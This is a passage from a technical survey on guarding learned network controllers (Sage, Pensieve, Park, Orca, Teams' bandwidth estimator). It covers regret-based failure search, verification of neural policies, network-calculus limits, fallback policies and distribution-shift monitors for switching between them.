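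For Sage, the reference is whichever of three hand-written rules does best in the scenario. The rules are BBR, Cubic and NewReno (an older rule that reacts to losses). ReGuard runs Sage and the three rules at once in separate copies of an emulated network, and changes the link in every copy at the same moment. For Park, the reference is the best of three simple rules, such as sending each job to the shortest queue. For Pensieve, the reference is the best sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks, which ReGuard finds by trying every sequence with the bandwidth that the scenario will actually supply. A real player doesn't have this information, so even an excellent policy would have some regret.

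The search found a scenario with a fast link and intermittent losses in which Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. Across all the scenarios found for Sage, the gap on a combined score for throughput, delay and loss averaged 64%, compared with under 2% on ordinary traces. Random search found an average gap of 41%. Park's gap in completion time averaged 43%, compared with 0.3% on ordinary workloads.

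One trace shows how Sage loses so much. When capacity dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11. The window took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier size, while BBR's took 50 milliseconds. Sage's slow recovery is clearly a fault if capacity returns soon, but its initial cut is reasonable. BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets in the second after the drop, and a link that stayed at 5 megabits per second would need 2.6 seconds to send that many.

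Park's fault is simpler. In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. The workload did not force this delay, so it is a good example of what regret can reveal.

Pensieve's figures are harder to interpret. Hè and colleagues report its gap on a logarithmic scale, where it averages 4.84 in the scenarios the search found and 1.09 on ordinary traces, a difference of several thousand times. The largest mismatch was on a link of 0.001 megabits per second, where Pensieve chose the highest bitrate, 4.3 megabits per second, and the reference chose the lowest, 0.3. If a chunk lasts four seconds, it takes nearly five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes at the reference's. The regret is large, but the video would be unwatchable with either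 choice, so an operator who wants useful results would have to exclude such links from the search.

### Rules that correct the policy

ReGuard uses the same comparisons to build a guard. In each high-regret scenario, it compares the learned policy's actions with those of the reference and labels each state "back off" if the policy acted too aggressively, "push harder" if it was too cautious, or "abstain" if the policy's action should stand or the evidence is unclear. A second program then searches for simple rules that predict the label from the measurements available at that moment.

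Each rule combines a few thresholds, which ReGuard takes from the policy's ordinary operation. One rule makes Sage send more aggressively when losses rise into the top 5% of their usual range, the round-trip time is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. It is meant for cases where Sage has reacted to losses that did not come from a full queue. A rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when little video is stored, recent downloads were very slow and the next chunk is large. An engineer can read these rules and object to them, which is impossible with the neural network itself.

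When a rule applies, ReGuard makes a small correction to the policy's action. For Sage, it adds or subtracts a fixed step Δ and keeps the result within the policy's permitted range. Pensieve and Park choose from a short list of options, so the rules exclude some of them and ReGuard takes the remaining option that the policy ranks highest. When no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the action unchanged. Once the rules are in place, ReGuard searches for failures of the corrected controller, adds them to its data and learns a new set of rules from all the data collected so far.

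The average gap that the search could find fell quickly over three rounds:

| | Sage | Park | Pensieve (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 63.8% | 33.5% | 4.84 |
| After one round | 15.3% | 6.2% | 1.93 |
| After two rounds | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.22 |
| After three rounds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.24 |
| Ordinary traces, no protection | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.09 |

Checking the rules takes little time. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision and uses 41% of that without the rules and about half with them.

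The usual alternative is to retrain the policy on the scenarios in which it failed. Hè and colleagues tried this in several ways, including a curriculum of increasingly difficult scenarios. Retraining Sage recovered only part of the lost throughput in the scenario where BBR had far outperformed it. Retraining also made the policies worse on ordinary traces, where the gap grew by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and roughly fifteenfold for Sage. This is probably because a neural network uses the same weights for every input, so a change that helps on lossy links also alters its behaviour elsewhere. ReGuard's rules narrowed the gap on ordinary traces by 19% to 36%.

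An experiment with Orca supports the same conclusion. Yen and colleagues retrained Orca for seven days on Sage's full set of environments, with an extra reward for sharing the link fairly. Its share of wins fell from 34% to 7% when it had the link to itself, and from 18% to 13% even with competing traffic, where the new reward was meant to help.

Hè and colleagues compare ReGuard with retraining, but they don't test switching the connection to BBR whenever one of ReGuard's rules applies. This is an obvious alternative because BBR did far better than Sage in the worst scenarios. Small corrections may well be better, since they avoid abrupt changes and keep Sage's advantages, but the results don't show this.

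The rule about losses could also harm other users. A high loss rate with a short round trip can mean that the losses are random, or that several connections are competing for a router with a very small buffer, which drops packets before any noticeable delay builds up. In the second case, sending more causes more losses for everyone. Sage's emulated tests had only one connection per link, and Hè and colleagues leave fairness between connections to future work. An operator would need to repeat the search with competing traffic before using such a rule on a public network.

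ReGuard limits its correction to each decision separately, as Orca does with its multiplier. Sage makes about 100 decisions a second, so if each correction made the window 2% larger than it would otherwise have been, a second of continuous corrections would make it about seven times as large. The rule should stop applying once the delivery rate rises out of its lowest tenth, but only if the measured rate responds promptly.

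### What the theorem does and does not bound

Hè and colleagues prove a result about their search. If ẽ is the scenario that the search returns, then

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ.

Here ε is the amount by which the search may fall short of the best scenario it could have returned, and δ is the amount by which, in the worst scenario, the practical reference may fall short of the best policy in Π. The regret found is a lower bound on the worst failure, so if the search finds a scenario in which Sage loses 64%, Sage's worst loss under the permitted conditions is at least 64%.

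Once the rules are in place, the operator needs to know how bad the remaining failures can be. Rearranging the inequality shows that the worst regret is at most R(ẽ) + ε + δ, but no one knows ε or δ. If the search finds a gap of 4% in the protected controller, but may have missed the worst scenario by 20 percentage points (ε) and the reference may be 5 points short (δ), the true worst gap could be as high as 29%. The theorem assumes a value of ε, and the paper acknowledges that it does not show that any particular search program achieves it.

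The fall in Sage's gap from 64% to 4% is still good evidence, because the same search had found serious failures before. But a search can also find little because the remaining failures are harder to find. Results on scenarios from Indago, an earlier tool for finding failures, give some reason for caution. After one round, the rules removed 85% of Pensieve's gap on unseen scenarios from ReGuard's own search but only 22% on Indago's scenarios, although the gaps there were much smaller to begin with. For Park, the figures were 79% and 36%.

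All of these experiments ran on a single server with emulated or simulated networks. An operator could use ReGuard to reject a controller, since one realistic scenario with a large loss is enough reason not to deploy it. Using ReGuard to approve a controller would require a limit on the remaining harm, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Learned estimators in video calls

Few operators have published accounts of learned congestion control in production, and the clearest ones concern video calls. A calling app has to estimate the available network capacity between callers to set its audio and video bitrates. Too high an estimate makes the video freeze, and too low an estimate makes it blurry.

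Meta (2024) took a cautious approach to using machine learning for bandwidth estimation. The company kept its rule-based estimator and trained models to recognise the type of network, for instance by judging whether packet losses are random or come from congestion. The app then applies settings that engineers have tuned for that type in simulations. If losses look random, for example, it holds the bitrate steady and sends extra data that lets the receiver reconstruct lost packets.

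The learned model can only choose among settings that engineers have tested, and it never sets a sending rate itself. If it chooses wrongly, the call gets a tested setting that doesn't suit it. The settings are stored on a server, so engineers can change them without updating the app. Meta reported small reductions in dropped connections and frozen video.

In October 2025, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization* that Teams had put a neural network into production. As late as July, *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed Microsoft Teams, Google Hangouts and Tencent Meeting as users of rule-based estimation. The neural network makes a new estimate every 60 milliseconds, directly from measurements of the arriving packets, which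 gives it much more freedom than Meta's models have.

Microsoft took most of its precautions before the full release. The researchers trained the network on records of about a million real calls that had used the old rule-based estimator, so it never had to explore on live calls. An earlier system, OnRL, did learn during live mobile video calls, with tight safeguards and a restricted set of actions, but the researchers consider this too risky at the scale of Teams. They also confined the centre of each estimate to a fixed range of bitrates. In laboratory comparisons, they selected the versions whose estimates stayed closest to the old estimator's for further testing.

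They then tested the neural network under 30 emulated network conditions. Its average score was higher than the old estimator's in most of them and at worst 0.008 lower, with typical scores between 1.4 and 4.3. Khairy and colleagues say this consistency guarantees safe deployment, but that claim is too strong because each score averages over many calls and real networks vary far more than the 30 emulated ones.

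Microsoft released the new estimator gradually. It first ran the estimator in shadow mode for a small group of users, which means the system did not act on the estimates. Microsoft then extended it to larger groups and finally ran a two-week randomised comparison that covered more than 25 million calls. Among calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.8% to 1.6%. Automatic scores for sound and picture barely changed.

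A comparison of this size is good evidence about typical calls but could easily miss a rare collapse. If the new estimator failed badly in one call out of 100,000, 25 million calls would include about 250 failures. Even if every affected user gave a poor rating, the share of poor calls would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice beside an improvement of 0.2 points. To find such failures, engineers would have to look for individual calls in which the estimate stayed low while delay and loss were also low, as happened with Orca.

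Khairy and colleagues do not describe a monitor that would switch a call back to the old estimator if the neural network failed during the call. Teams could run either estimator during the randomised comparison, so the old one was available as a fallback.

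## Proving properties of a learned policy before it runs

ReGuard's search can find serious failures but cannot prove that none remain. A certificate, by contrast, is a machine-checked proof that a policy has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Its value to an operator depends on how much harm the property rules out and how well the range matches the real network.

### From a sentence to a proof

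An engineer might require a congestion controller never to enlarge its window while queueing delay is high. Let X be the set of states in which delay is high, Y the set of actions that do not enlarge the window, and π the policy. The requirement is then

π(s) ∈ Y for every s in X.

Yang and colleagues use a two-part requirement of this form, with queueing delay scaled from 0 to 1. The window must not grow if all recent delays are at least 0.75, and it must not shrink if all are at most 0.25. A separate robustness property allows the window to change by at most 1% when the measured delay is wrong by up to 5%.

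Testing sample states cannot prove such a property, because there are too many states to test them all. Abstract interpretation runs a whole range of inputs through the policy at once. For example, a toy policy with a single neuron might be a = 0.4 − 0.8·max(0, d), where d is the delay. As in Orca, the controller sets the window to 2^(2a) times the one Cubic computes. Suppose d ranges from 0.5 to 1. Then max(0, d) has the same range, and 0.8 times that lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so a lies between −0.4 and 0. Since a is never positive, the policy never raises the window above Cubic's at these delays. For a real neural network, the analysis repeats these steps layer by layer.

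The exact wording of the property matters even here. Suppose the last window was 100 packets and Cubic now proposes 110. With a between −0.4 and 0, the new window lies between 63 and 110, so it may still be larger than the last one. The toy policy would therefore fail the test used by Yang and colleagues, which compares the new window with the previous one.

Interval arithmetic can also raise false alarms. The expression max(0, d) − max(0, d) is always 0, but the method treats the two terms as independent, so for d between 0.5 and 1 it returns the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The true value always lies inside the computed interval, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed proof may mean only that the interval was too wide.

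Cutting the input range into ten pieces narrows the computed output range for each piece to −0.05 to 0.05, which is enough to prove that the result stays within 0.05 of zero. No number of pieces would prove that the result is never positive, because the computed upper end always stays above zero. Tracking how the terms depend on each other would show that they cancel, but it takes more computing time.

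### Checking several decisions in a row

Orca's collapse showed that acceptable decisions can add up to a bad result, so a proof about one decision is often too weak. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) present whiRL, which checks sequences of decisions by combining neural network verification with model checking, which examines how a system can move from state to state. They tested it on Pensieve, the congestion controller Aurora, and DeepRM, which assigns a cluster's processors and memory to jobs.

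In whiRL, a state is the input to the neural network. For Aurora, this is a history of ten entries for each of three measurements: how far latency is above its minimum, whether it is rising, and the ratio of packets sent to packets received. After each decision, a new entry for each measurement replaces the oldest one. The engineer specifies which new entries are possible and which states are bad. To check k steps, whiRL makes k copies of the neural network and adds constraints that link each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. A solver then searches for values that satisfy every constraint but break the requirement. If none exist, the requirement holds for k steps. Otherwise, the engineer gets a concrete counterexample.

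Proving such properties is practical because the neural networks are small. Aurora has 48 neurons, Pensieve 384 and DeepRM 20. But a neuron that computes max(0, x) either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 48 neurons have about 280 trillion on-off combinations, and eight copies of the network have more than 10¹¹⁵. The solver rules out most of them without trying each one, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

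| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No counterexample up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Counterexample with 2 steps |
| Aurora | When at least half the packets are lost and latency is low, cut the rate at once | Counterexample with 1 step |
| Aurora | In the same conditions, eventually cut the rate | No counterexample up to 8 steps; no answer within 24 hours for 9 or 10 |
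| Pensieve | On a fast connection, eventually leave the lowest bitrate | Counterexamples at every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | On a slow connection, eventually choose the lowest bitrate | No counterexample from 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | Start a waiting job when there is room (two versions) | One proved, one counterexample with 1 step |
| DeepRM | Start no job when the cluster is full (two versions) | Counterexamples to both with 1 step |

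The paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM requirement in the first pair whiRL proved. The failures on a full cluster are less serious than they might seem, because a simple guard can block the job.

In excellent network conditions, Aurora kept lowering its sending rate until it reached the minimum, then stayed there. This failure is more worrying because a guard that checks one action at a time could miss it.

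The word "eventually" in the table has a narrow meaning. For Aurora, whiRL looked for loops where the controller returns to an earlier state without taking a good action. The search would miss a loop longer than the limit, or a run of bad decisions that never exactly repeats. For Pensieve, eight steps correspond to a 36-second video. The requirement for slow connections also forbids only an unbroken run of higher bitrates. That may be why ReGuard still found a case in which Pensieve chose the highest bitrate on an almost dead link, though each project also trained its own copy of the policy.

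Eliyahu and colleagues had to alter the policies before they could check them. They replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with max(0, x) and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM always pick the highest-ranked option instead of choosing at random. The results apply to those variants. Some of the counterexamples may be impossible in practice, because the rules for what can happen next sometimes allow sequences that no real network would produce. The positive results are unaffected, because a requirement that holds for every allowed sequence also holds for the real ones.

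An invariant would extend such proofs to runs of any length. It is a condition that holds at the start and after every possible step, such as membership in the recoverable set. Eliyahu and colleagues leave finding invariants for these systems to future work.

### Training a policy to pass

Longer training did not fix the failures that whiRL found. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. Aurora satisfied two of the four requirements after the first round and never satisfied the other two. They suspect that the reward penalizes some bad outcomes heavily and barely accounts for others.

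Canopy, Yang and colleagues' training method, puts the requirement into the reward. A plain pass or fail would give training little to work with, because a new policy nearly always fails and small improvements would earn nothing. Canopy instead uses the share of the computed output interval that lies inside the permitted range:

D = length of (output interval ∩ permitted range) / length of output interval.

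In the toy example, the window can change by −37 to +10 packets. Only changes of zero or less are permitted, so D is 37/47, or 0.79. If training moved the interval to between −45 and +2, D would rise to 0.96, but the requirement would still fail. The full reward at each step is (1 − λ) times Orca's ordinary reward plus λ times D. Yang and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.25 and the range of delays divided into five pieces.

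The Canopy measurements also show that an ordinary reward is not enough. As Orca trained in the usual way, its reward rose while its score for the requirement fell. Training with Canopy improved that score and lowered the ordinary reward only slightly.

Canopy's main benefit in emulated tests was lower delay. Yang and colleagues used the 22 link-capacity traces on which they had recorded Orca's failures, with small router buffers that hold one path's worth of data and large ones that hold five. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. Compared with Cubic's, it was 13% to 47% lower with small buffers and 57% to 84% lower with large ones. Canopy also used 2 to 7 percentage points more of the link than Vegas, an older hand-written rule that slows down when delay rises.

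On links with large buffers and rapidly changing capacity, Canopy kept delay low, but its link utilization was 7.5% lower than Orca's because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42% but reduced utilization by about 10%. A version trained for the robustness property lost at most 2% of its utilization under the measurement errors that had reduced Orca's by up to 18%.

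### How much Canopy certifies

None of these controllers had a proof that covers every input. At each step of the test runs, Yang and colleagues divided the range of delays into 50 parts and tried to prove the requirement for each part.

| | Canopy | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces proved, high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Pieces proved, low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% |
| Steps with all 50 pieces proved, high delay | 50–66% | about a quarter or less |

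Canopy clearly does better, but its proof for high delay was incomplete at a third to a half of the steps. Some of the unproven parts may be false alarms and others real violations, and the figures do not separate them. Each proof also varies only the delay and holds the throughput, loss rate and other measurements at the values observed at that moment, so a proof made at 1% loss does not cover the same delays at 5% loss. The percentages therefore describe conditions close to the test runs and could be quite different on a new network.

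A controller with a complete proof could still fail seriously. One that never changes its window satisfies both parts of the requirement and the robustness property for every input. If its window is 12 packets on a link that needs 333, it wastes 96% of the capacity. The ordinary reward discourages this behavior during training but does not guarantee that the controller avoids it. A requirement that the window eventually grow would rule it out, but Yang and colleagues note that Canopy does not support requirements over time because these need a model of how the network responds.

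The work appeared at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, according to *Publications and Related Works*, the publication list of LDOS, a research project at the University of Texas at Austin. The 2024 version uses certificates to guide training and score tests, but the live controller does not use them. An engineer could compute a certificate before each decision and hand control to Cubic whenever the proof failed. At the rates above, Cubic would make a third to a half of the decisions.

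A much simpler guard can enforce the same requirement at run time. When delay is high, it keeps the old window if the new one would be larger. This takes one comparison and works for any policy. Certificates seem more useful for the robustness property, which concerns measurements that might have occurred but did not, and for finding out before release how often such a guard would intervene.

### Proving a readable rule instead

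Another approach is to replace the neural network with a rule short enough to read, and prove more about it. CCAC, a tool that Venkat Arun and colleagues presented in 2021, checks hand-written congestion controllers against a model of a network path that has a fixed capacity but can adversarially delay packets up to a set limit. With a limit of 40 milliseconds, a link of 100 megabits per second could withhold up to 333 packets and then release them together. A solver searches for a pattern of delays that makes the rule break a stated requirement, such as using at least half the link. The proof covers the closed loop because the model includes the controller's effect on the queue and the queue's effect on later measurements.

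The adversary represents many real causes of irregular delay, including wireless links that send packets in batches. Delays in real networks are not chosen to defeat a controller, so some of the failures that CCAC finds may be very rare. But a proof that holds against the adversary applies to any path that fits the model, whatever causes the delays. This excludes paths that delay packets longer than the model allows.

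CCmatic, which Anup Agarwal and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the same kind of model to design a controller. One program proposes a short rule, and a solver searches for network behaviour that makes the rule fail. Later proposals must handle every such behaviour found so far, and the process ends when the solver can find none that makes the latest rule fail. According to UT Austin's *"Solving" Congestion Control*, the tool produced the first controller that limits losses to a constant number of packets per round trip on many real paths, using an idea that human designers had missed for decades.

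Proofs about one connection do not show how several will share a link. The same research group proved that every existing controller designed to keep delay bounded can starve some connections, leaving them almost nothing while another takes nearly the whole link. This happens because these controllers settle at a nearly constant delay on a steady link, so small errors in measuring that delay cause large errors in the sending rate.

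For example, suppose a rule is meant to keep four of a connection's packets in the queue, so it sets the target rate to four packets divided by the measured queueing delay. Two connections follow this rule and share a queue with a delay of 1 millisecond. One measures the delay correctly, so its target rate is 48 megabits per second. The other's acknowledgements arrive 9 milliseconds late, so it measures 10 milliseconds and its target rate is only 4.8 megabits per second. Canopy's requirement also makes a controller respond to delay, and a certificate for a single connection does not protect against this kind of unfairness.

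Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) study the relationship between congestion signals and sending rates, which they call a contract. They find that the choice of contract forces trade-offs between performance goals such as fairness and low delay, and that many contracts lead to starvation. Better training cannot remove these trade-offs if the learned policy still follows the same contract, so an engineer would benefit from working out which contract it follows.

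Researchers have also tried to turn learned controllers into readable ones. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (Sharan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes training a neural network and then extracting a small set of rules that imitate it. The extraction proves nothing by itself, but an engineer can inspect the rules, and a tool such as CCAC might be able to check them. Verified rules would also make a good fallback policy.

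### Combining guarantees across a network

Queues in a network send traffic to one another, so a limit that is safe at one router can overload the next. The traditional way to handle this is network calculus, which uses envelopes, or upper limits on how much traffic can arrive in any period. For example, an envelope might allow a burst of 100 packets plus 1,000 packets per second, or at most 110 packets in any 10 milliseconds. From an envelope and a guaranteed minimum service rate, an engineer can calculate the longest possible queue.

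Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, propose using envelopes while the network runs. Their guarantee covers the executed action and makes no assumption about the learned policy, which could even be malicious. At short, regular intervals, the policy proposes how much each queue should send. A component called the certified operator changes the proposal if necessary so that it meets every limit. The rule for keeping a queue within its cap is

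s ≥ q + A − Q,

where s is the number of packets to remove, q is the number waiting, A is the most that can arrive during the interval, and Q is the cap. With 300 packets waiting, at most 250 arriving and a cap of 500, the queue must lose at least 50. If the policy proposes 20, the operator raises it.

The operator then passes the next router an upper limit on what it will send. If two routers are each guaranteed to send at most 100 packets in an interval, the router that receives from both needs to handle at most 200 from them, whatever their policies. Bilal and colleagues prove that the guarantees combine in this way when traffic never returns to a router it has left.

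Loops need an extra condition, because a router's output can return as part of its input. If half of any extra traffic returns each time round, an extra 100 packets bring back 50, then 25, and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If all of the extra traffic returned, the total would grow without limit. The required condition, known as small gain, is that disturbances shrink as they go round the loop. It resembles the test for cycles that can sustain a metastable failure.

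Discarding a packet also counts as removing it, so an operator could keep every queue short by discarding traffic. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum rate of service for important traffic and a maximum on discards, but these limits may conflict. If two queues must each send 150 packets and the link can carry only 200, no action meets both requirements. The certified operator then reports that the problem is infeasible, runs a fallback that breaks the limits as little as possible, and records the size of the violation. It offers no firm guarantee for that interval, even though operators most need one during overload.

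The guarantee also depends on the machine doing what the operator requests. A real scheduler may send fewer packets than its target because it works in batches or shares the link with other traffic. Bilal and colleagues therefore assume that it sends at least a fraction κ of its target. If κ is 0.8, the operator has to request 63 packets to be sure of sending 50.

They suggest estimating κ from live measurements, for instance by taking the value that the scheduler exceeds 99% of the time and subtracting a safety margin. At a thousand intervals a second, the remaining 1% would be ten intervals, so the guarantee depends heavily on the margin. Their tests used a software model of the network, and they leave measurements on Linux schedulers and network hardware to future work.

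## Deciding when to switch to a fallback, and when to switch back

Limits and certificates don't prevent every failure, so an operator also needs a fallback policy and a rule for when it takes over. Switching too late lets harm build up, and switching too early loses the benefit of the learned policy. The rule must also cover switching back, because switching repeatedly between two policies can make a system unstable even if each works well alone.

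### What a fallback must be able to do

A fallback policy takes over when the system is already in trouble, so it must be able to move the system towards safety from any state it might inherit, including states it would never have produced itself. Mao and colleagues, who built a learned load balancer for web requests, point out that the fallback need not perform especially well. A cleverer rule might give faster responses than their shortest-queue fallback, but the fallback only has to drain the queues.

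This kind of recovery is possible only if the effects of bad actions wear off, as they do for a badly placed request but not for deleted data.

Keeping the fallback ready must also use few resources. The buffer-based video rule is close to ideal, because the player already knows how much video it has stored. Other fallbacks need preparation. *The Streaming Reservoir Convergence Theorem* (2026) describes a media application that keeps spare streams from other providers. A spare starts within 200 to 500 milliseconds if the player has already fetched that stream's list of chunks, and in 2 to 4 seconds if it hasn't.

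In robotics, some researchers have large AI models generate a fallback plan on the spot, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Such a plan may suit an unusual situation better than a fixed rule. But nobody has tested it before it takes control, so it lacks the main advantage of a fallback.

### Learning on live traffic

Mao and colleagues wanted their load balancer to keep learning while in use, because no simulator can cover every change in traffic. They tested this on ten simulated servers whose speeds differed by up to a factor of seven. For each request, the policy chose a server and a timeout. If no answer came before the timeout, the balancer hedged by sending a copy of the request to another server. Hedging helps when one server is slow, but every copy adds work, and the simulated servers did not cancel leftover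 copies.

When any queue reached 100 requests, the fallback took over, made no copies, and stayed in control until all the queues had drained. The workload then changed suddenly three times. The share of small requests increased, the arrival rate doubled, and the servers' speeds were shuffled. Each time, the learned policy soon pushed a queue past 100 requests and the fallback stepped in. Queues stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds while the policy adapted. In a separate run without the fallback, a policy learning from scratch made so many copies and chose servers so badly that the queues grew without limit.

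The learner needs a penalty for triggering the fallback. In each interval, its cost per unit of time is

M + βF,

where M is the number of unfinished requests, including copies, F is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise, and β is 500. Suppose an untrained policy leaves 150 requests unfinished on average and the fallback leaves 60. Without the penalty, the easiest way to reduce the cost is to overfill a queue so that the fallback takes over, and training can get stuck there. With the penalty, time under the fallback costs 560, so the learner does better by avoiding the alarm.

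Such a penalty might also steer the learner away from the best policy. Mao and colleagues prove a condition under which this does not happen. Let B be the set of unsafe states, and change the problem so that entering B incurs an infinite penalty and the system can never leave. If the best policy for the original problem never enters B, it is also the best policy for the changed problem. In the proof, a state is doomed if every action there could lead to B or to another doomed state. The best policy never visits a doomed state, so its score stays the same, and no other policy's score can rise.

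The theorem requires that some policy be certain to avoid the alarm. No policy in the simulation can be, because requests arrive at random. There is always a tiny chance that a thousand arrive before any server finishes one, and ten queues can hold only 990 without an alarm. The experiment also used a penalty of 500 instead of an infinite one, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The theorem does suggest setting the alarm above the queue lengths that the best policy reaches. If that policy sometimes lets a queue reach 120 during a burst, an alarm at 100 will train the learner to be too cautious.

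### Can the guarded system do worse than its fallback?

Mao and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the guarded policy never performs worse than the fallback. They report that early in training the guarded policy regularly triggered the alarm and sometimes, though "rarely", exceeded the 100-millisecond objective. The fallback also has to start from a queue of at least 100, which it might never have reached if it had been in control all along.

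A policy can also perform badly without triggering the alarm. If it keeps the longest queue at 90 when the fallback would have kept it at 5, users wait longer and the monitor detects nothing. For example, Park, the load balancer that Hè and colleagues tested, sends jobs to slow servers while fast ones are idle, so jobs are delayed long before any queue reaches 100.

Once it had adapted, the policy of Mao and colleagues outperformed the fallback, cutting both mean and 90th-percentile response time by 9.8% on one workload and 11.5% on another compared with the best fixed rule. So the fallback limits how bad the learning period gets, provided the system is not overloaded, and the operator accepts some loss during that period for a later gain. An operator who needs the stronger guarantee would have to measure the fallback too. For large services, Mao and colleagues suggest running a fixed rule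 on part of the traffic and treating the policy as unsafe if it performs much worse than that rule.

### Switching on doubt

Rotman and colleagues tried to switch as soon as a policy's decisions became unreliable, before a problem such as a long queue appeared. They compared three signals of uncertainty on Pensieve, with the buffer-based rule as the fallback.

One signal is unfamiliar input. After each chunk of video, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds. It passes the latest five pairs (30 for artificial data) to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of its training data and labels anything outside as unfamiliar. The buffer-based rule takes over after three unfamiliar results in a row.

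Another signal is disagreement among policies. The monitor runs five copies of Pensieve that were trained with different random starting values but are otherwise the same. It discards the two whose outputs are furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ in the probabilities they give each bitrate.

The last signal is disagreement about value, the expected total reward from the current state onwards. Five neural networks estimate this for a single Pensieve policy, and the monitor again drops the two estimates furthest from the average. Disagreement is the sum of the remaining three estimates' distances from their mean, so estimates of 40, 42 and 44 give 4, while 10, 42 and 74 give 64.

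For both kinds of disagreement, the system switches only if the variance of the measure over five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row. Taken literally, this rule would miss three estimates that disagree widely but by the same amount at every step.

Rotman and colleagues trained and tested on every combination of their six data sets, giving six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs overlap somewhat, since two of the artificial sets are both exponential and differ only in average speed. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well on matched pairs. On those pairs, the guarded versions beat the buffer-based rule but did worse than Pensieve alone because of false alarms.

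| Signal | Training time | Time per decision | Results on mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Best mean and best worst case |
| Disagreement among policies | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Slightly the best median, but a mean below that of random choice |
| Disagreement about value | About 4 hours per estimate | 4 ms | Highest peak, with a lower mean and worst case than unfamiliar input |

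All three improved on unguarded Pensieve in the mean, the median and the worst case. Policy disagreement seems to have failed because several strategies can be equally good. Its five policies disagreed even on familiar networks, so its threshold had to be high, and it missed real problems. An operator who mainly wants to avoid disasters should choose the input signal, which also needed by far the least computation. The ranking might change at other, untested thresholds.

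These running times are negligible for a video player that decides every few seconds. But 3 or 4 milliseconds would be a large part of the 10 milliseconds that the congestion controller Sage has for each decision.

### When unfamiliar input is harmless

Input monitors assume that a policy performs worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) found that this held for a learned controller of road traffic signals. The study compared how vehicles divided among the signal's phases in training and in use, measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. As this gap grew, the controller let through a smaller share of the traffic. But performance also fell when the division stayed the same and the total number of vehicles rose or fell, so a monitor that watched only the division would not have detected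 those changes.

More elaborate detectors have not clearly worked better. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average and a measure of similarity to the training data. On standard reinforcement learning tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no added benefit from comparing how likely each change of state is forwards and backwards in time.

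Where possible, it seems better to estimate the policy's error directly. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* for a model that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. Phones send known symbols, called pilots, along with their data. The monitor hides some pilots from the model, has the model reconstruct them, and compares the result with what the antenna received, after allowing for noise. In simulations, switching to a conventional estimator when the model's error was higher cut the mean squared error by 42% to 61%, compared with always using the model.

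But the same switching rule could make the service much worse. In one set of simulations, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed when the system chose whichever estimator had the lower squared error, compared with 16% to 17% when it used only the conventional estimator. For the receiver, the size of an error matters less than whether it corrupts the data. A revised measure that accounted for the receiver reduced failures to between 19% and 20%, still more than with the conventional estimator alone. Engineers should therefore test a switching rule against the outcome users care about, with the fallback running alone as the baseline.

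### Choosing the threshold

A more sensitive monitor detects problems earlier but raises more false alarms. A two-hour film in four-second chunks involves 1,800 decisions, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision would cause 18 needless alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row before switching would reduce this to about one needless switch in every 550 films if alarms were independent, but they are far from independent. In Rotman and colleagues' method for recorded networks, each check covers 14 download speeds, 13 of which also appear in the next check, so one unusual speed can cause several alarms in a row. The requirement also delays a justified switch by two chunks, or eight seconds of video.

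A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the evidence more efficiently, and Darabi and colleagues chose this method. In its simplest form, the monitor keeps a score g and updates it after each measurement x:

g ← max(0, g + x − m − a).

Here m is the normal error and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the score g exceeds a limit h. If m is 10, a is 2 and h is 12, a single error of 20 raises the score by only 8, while five errors of 15 in a row raise it to 15 and trigger the alarm. The limit still needs calibration. With 100 calibration windows, Darabi and colleagues met their false-alarm target in 113 of 135 test cases. Allowing for unusually large errors raised this to 128 cases, and doubling the number of windows raised it to all 135.

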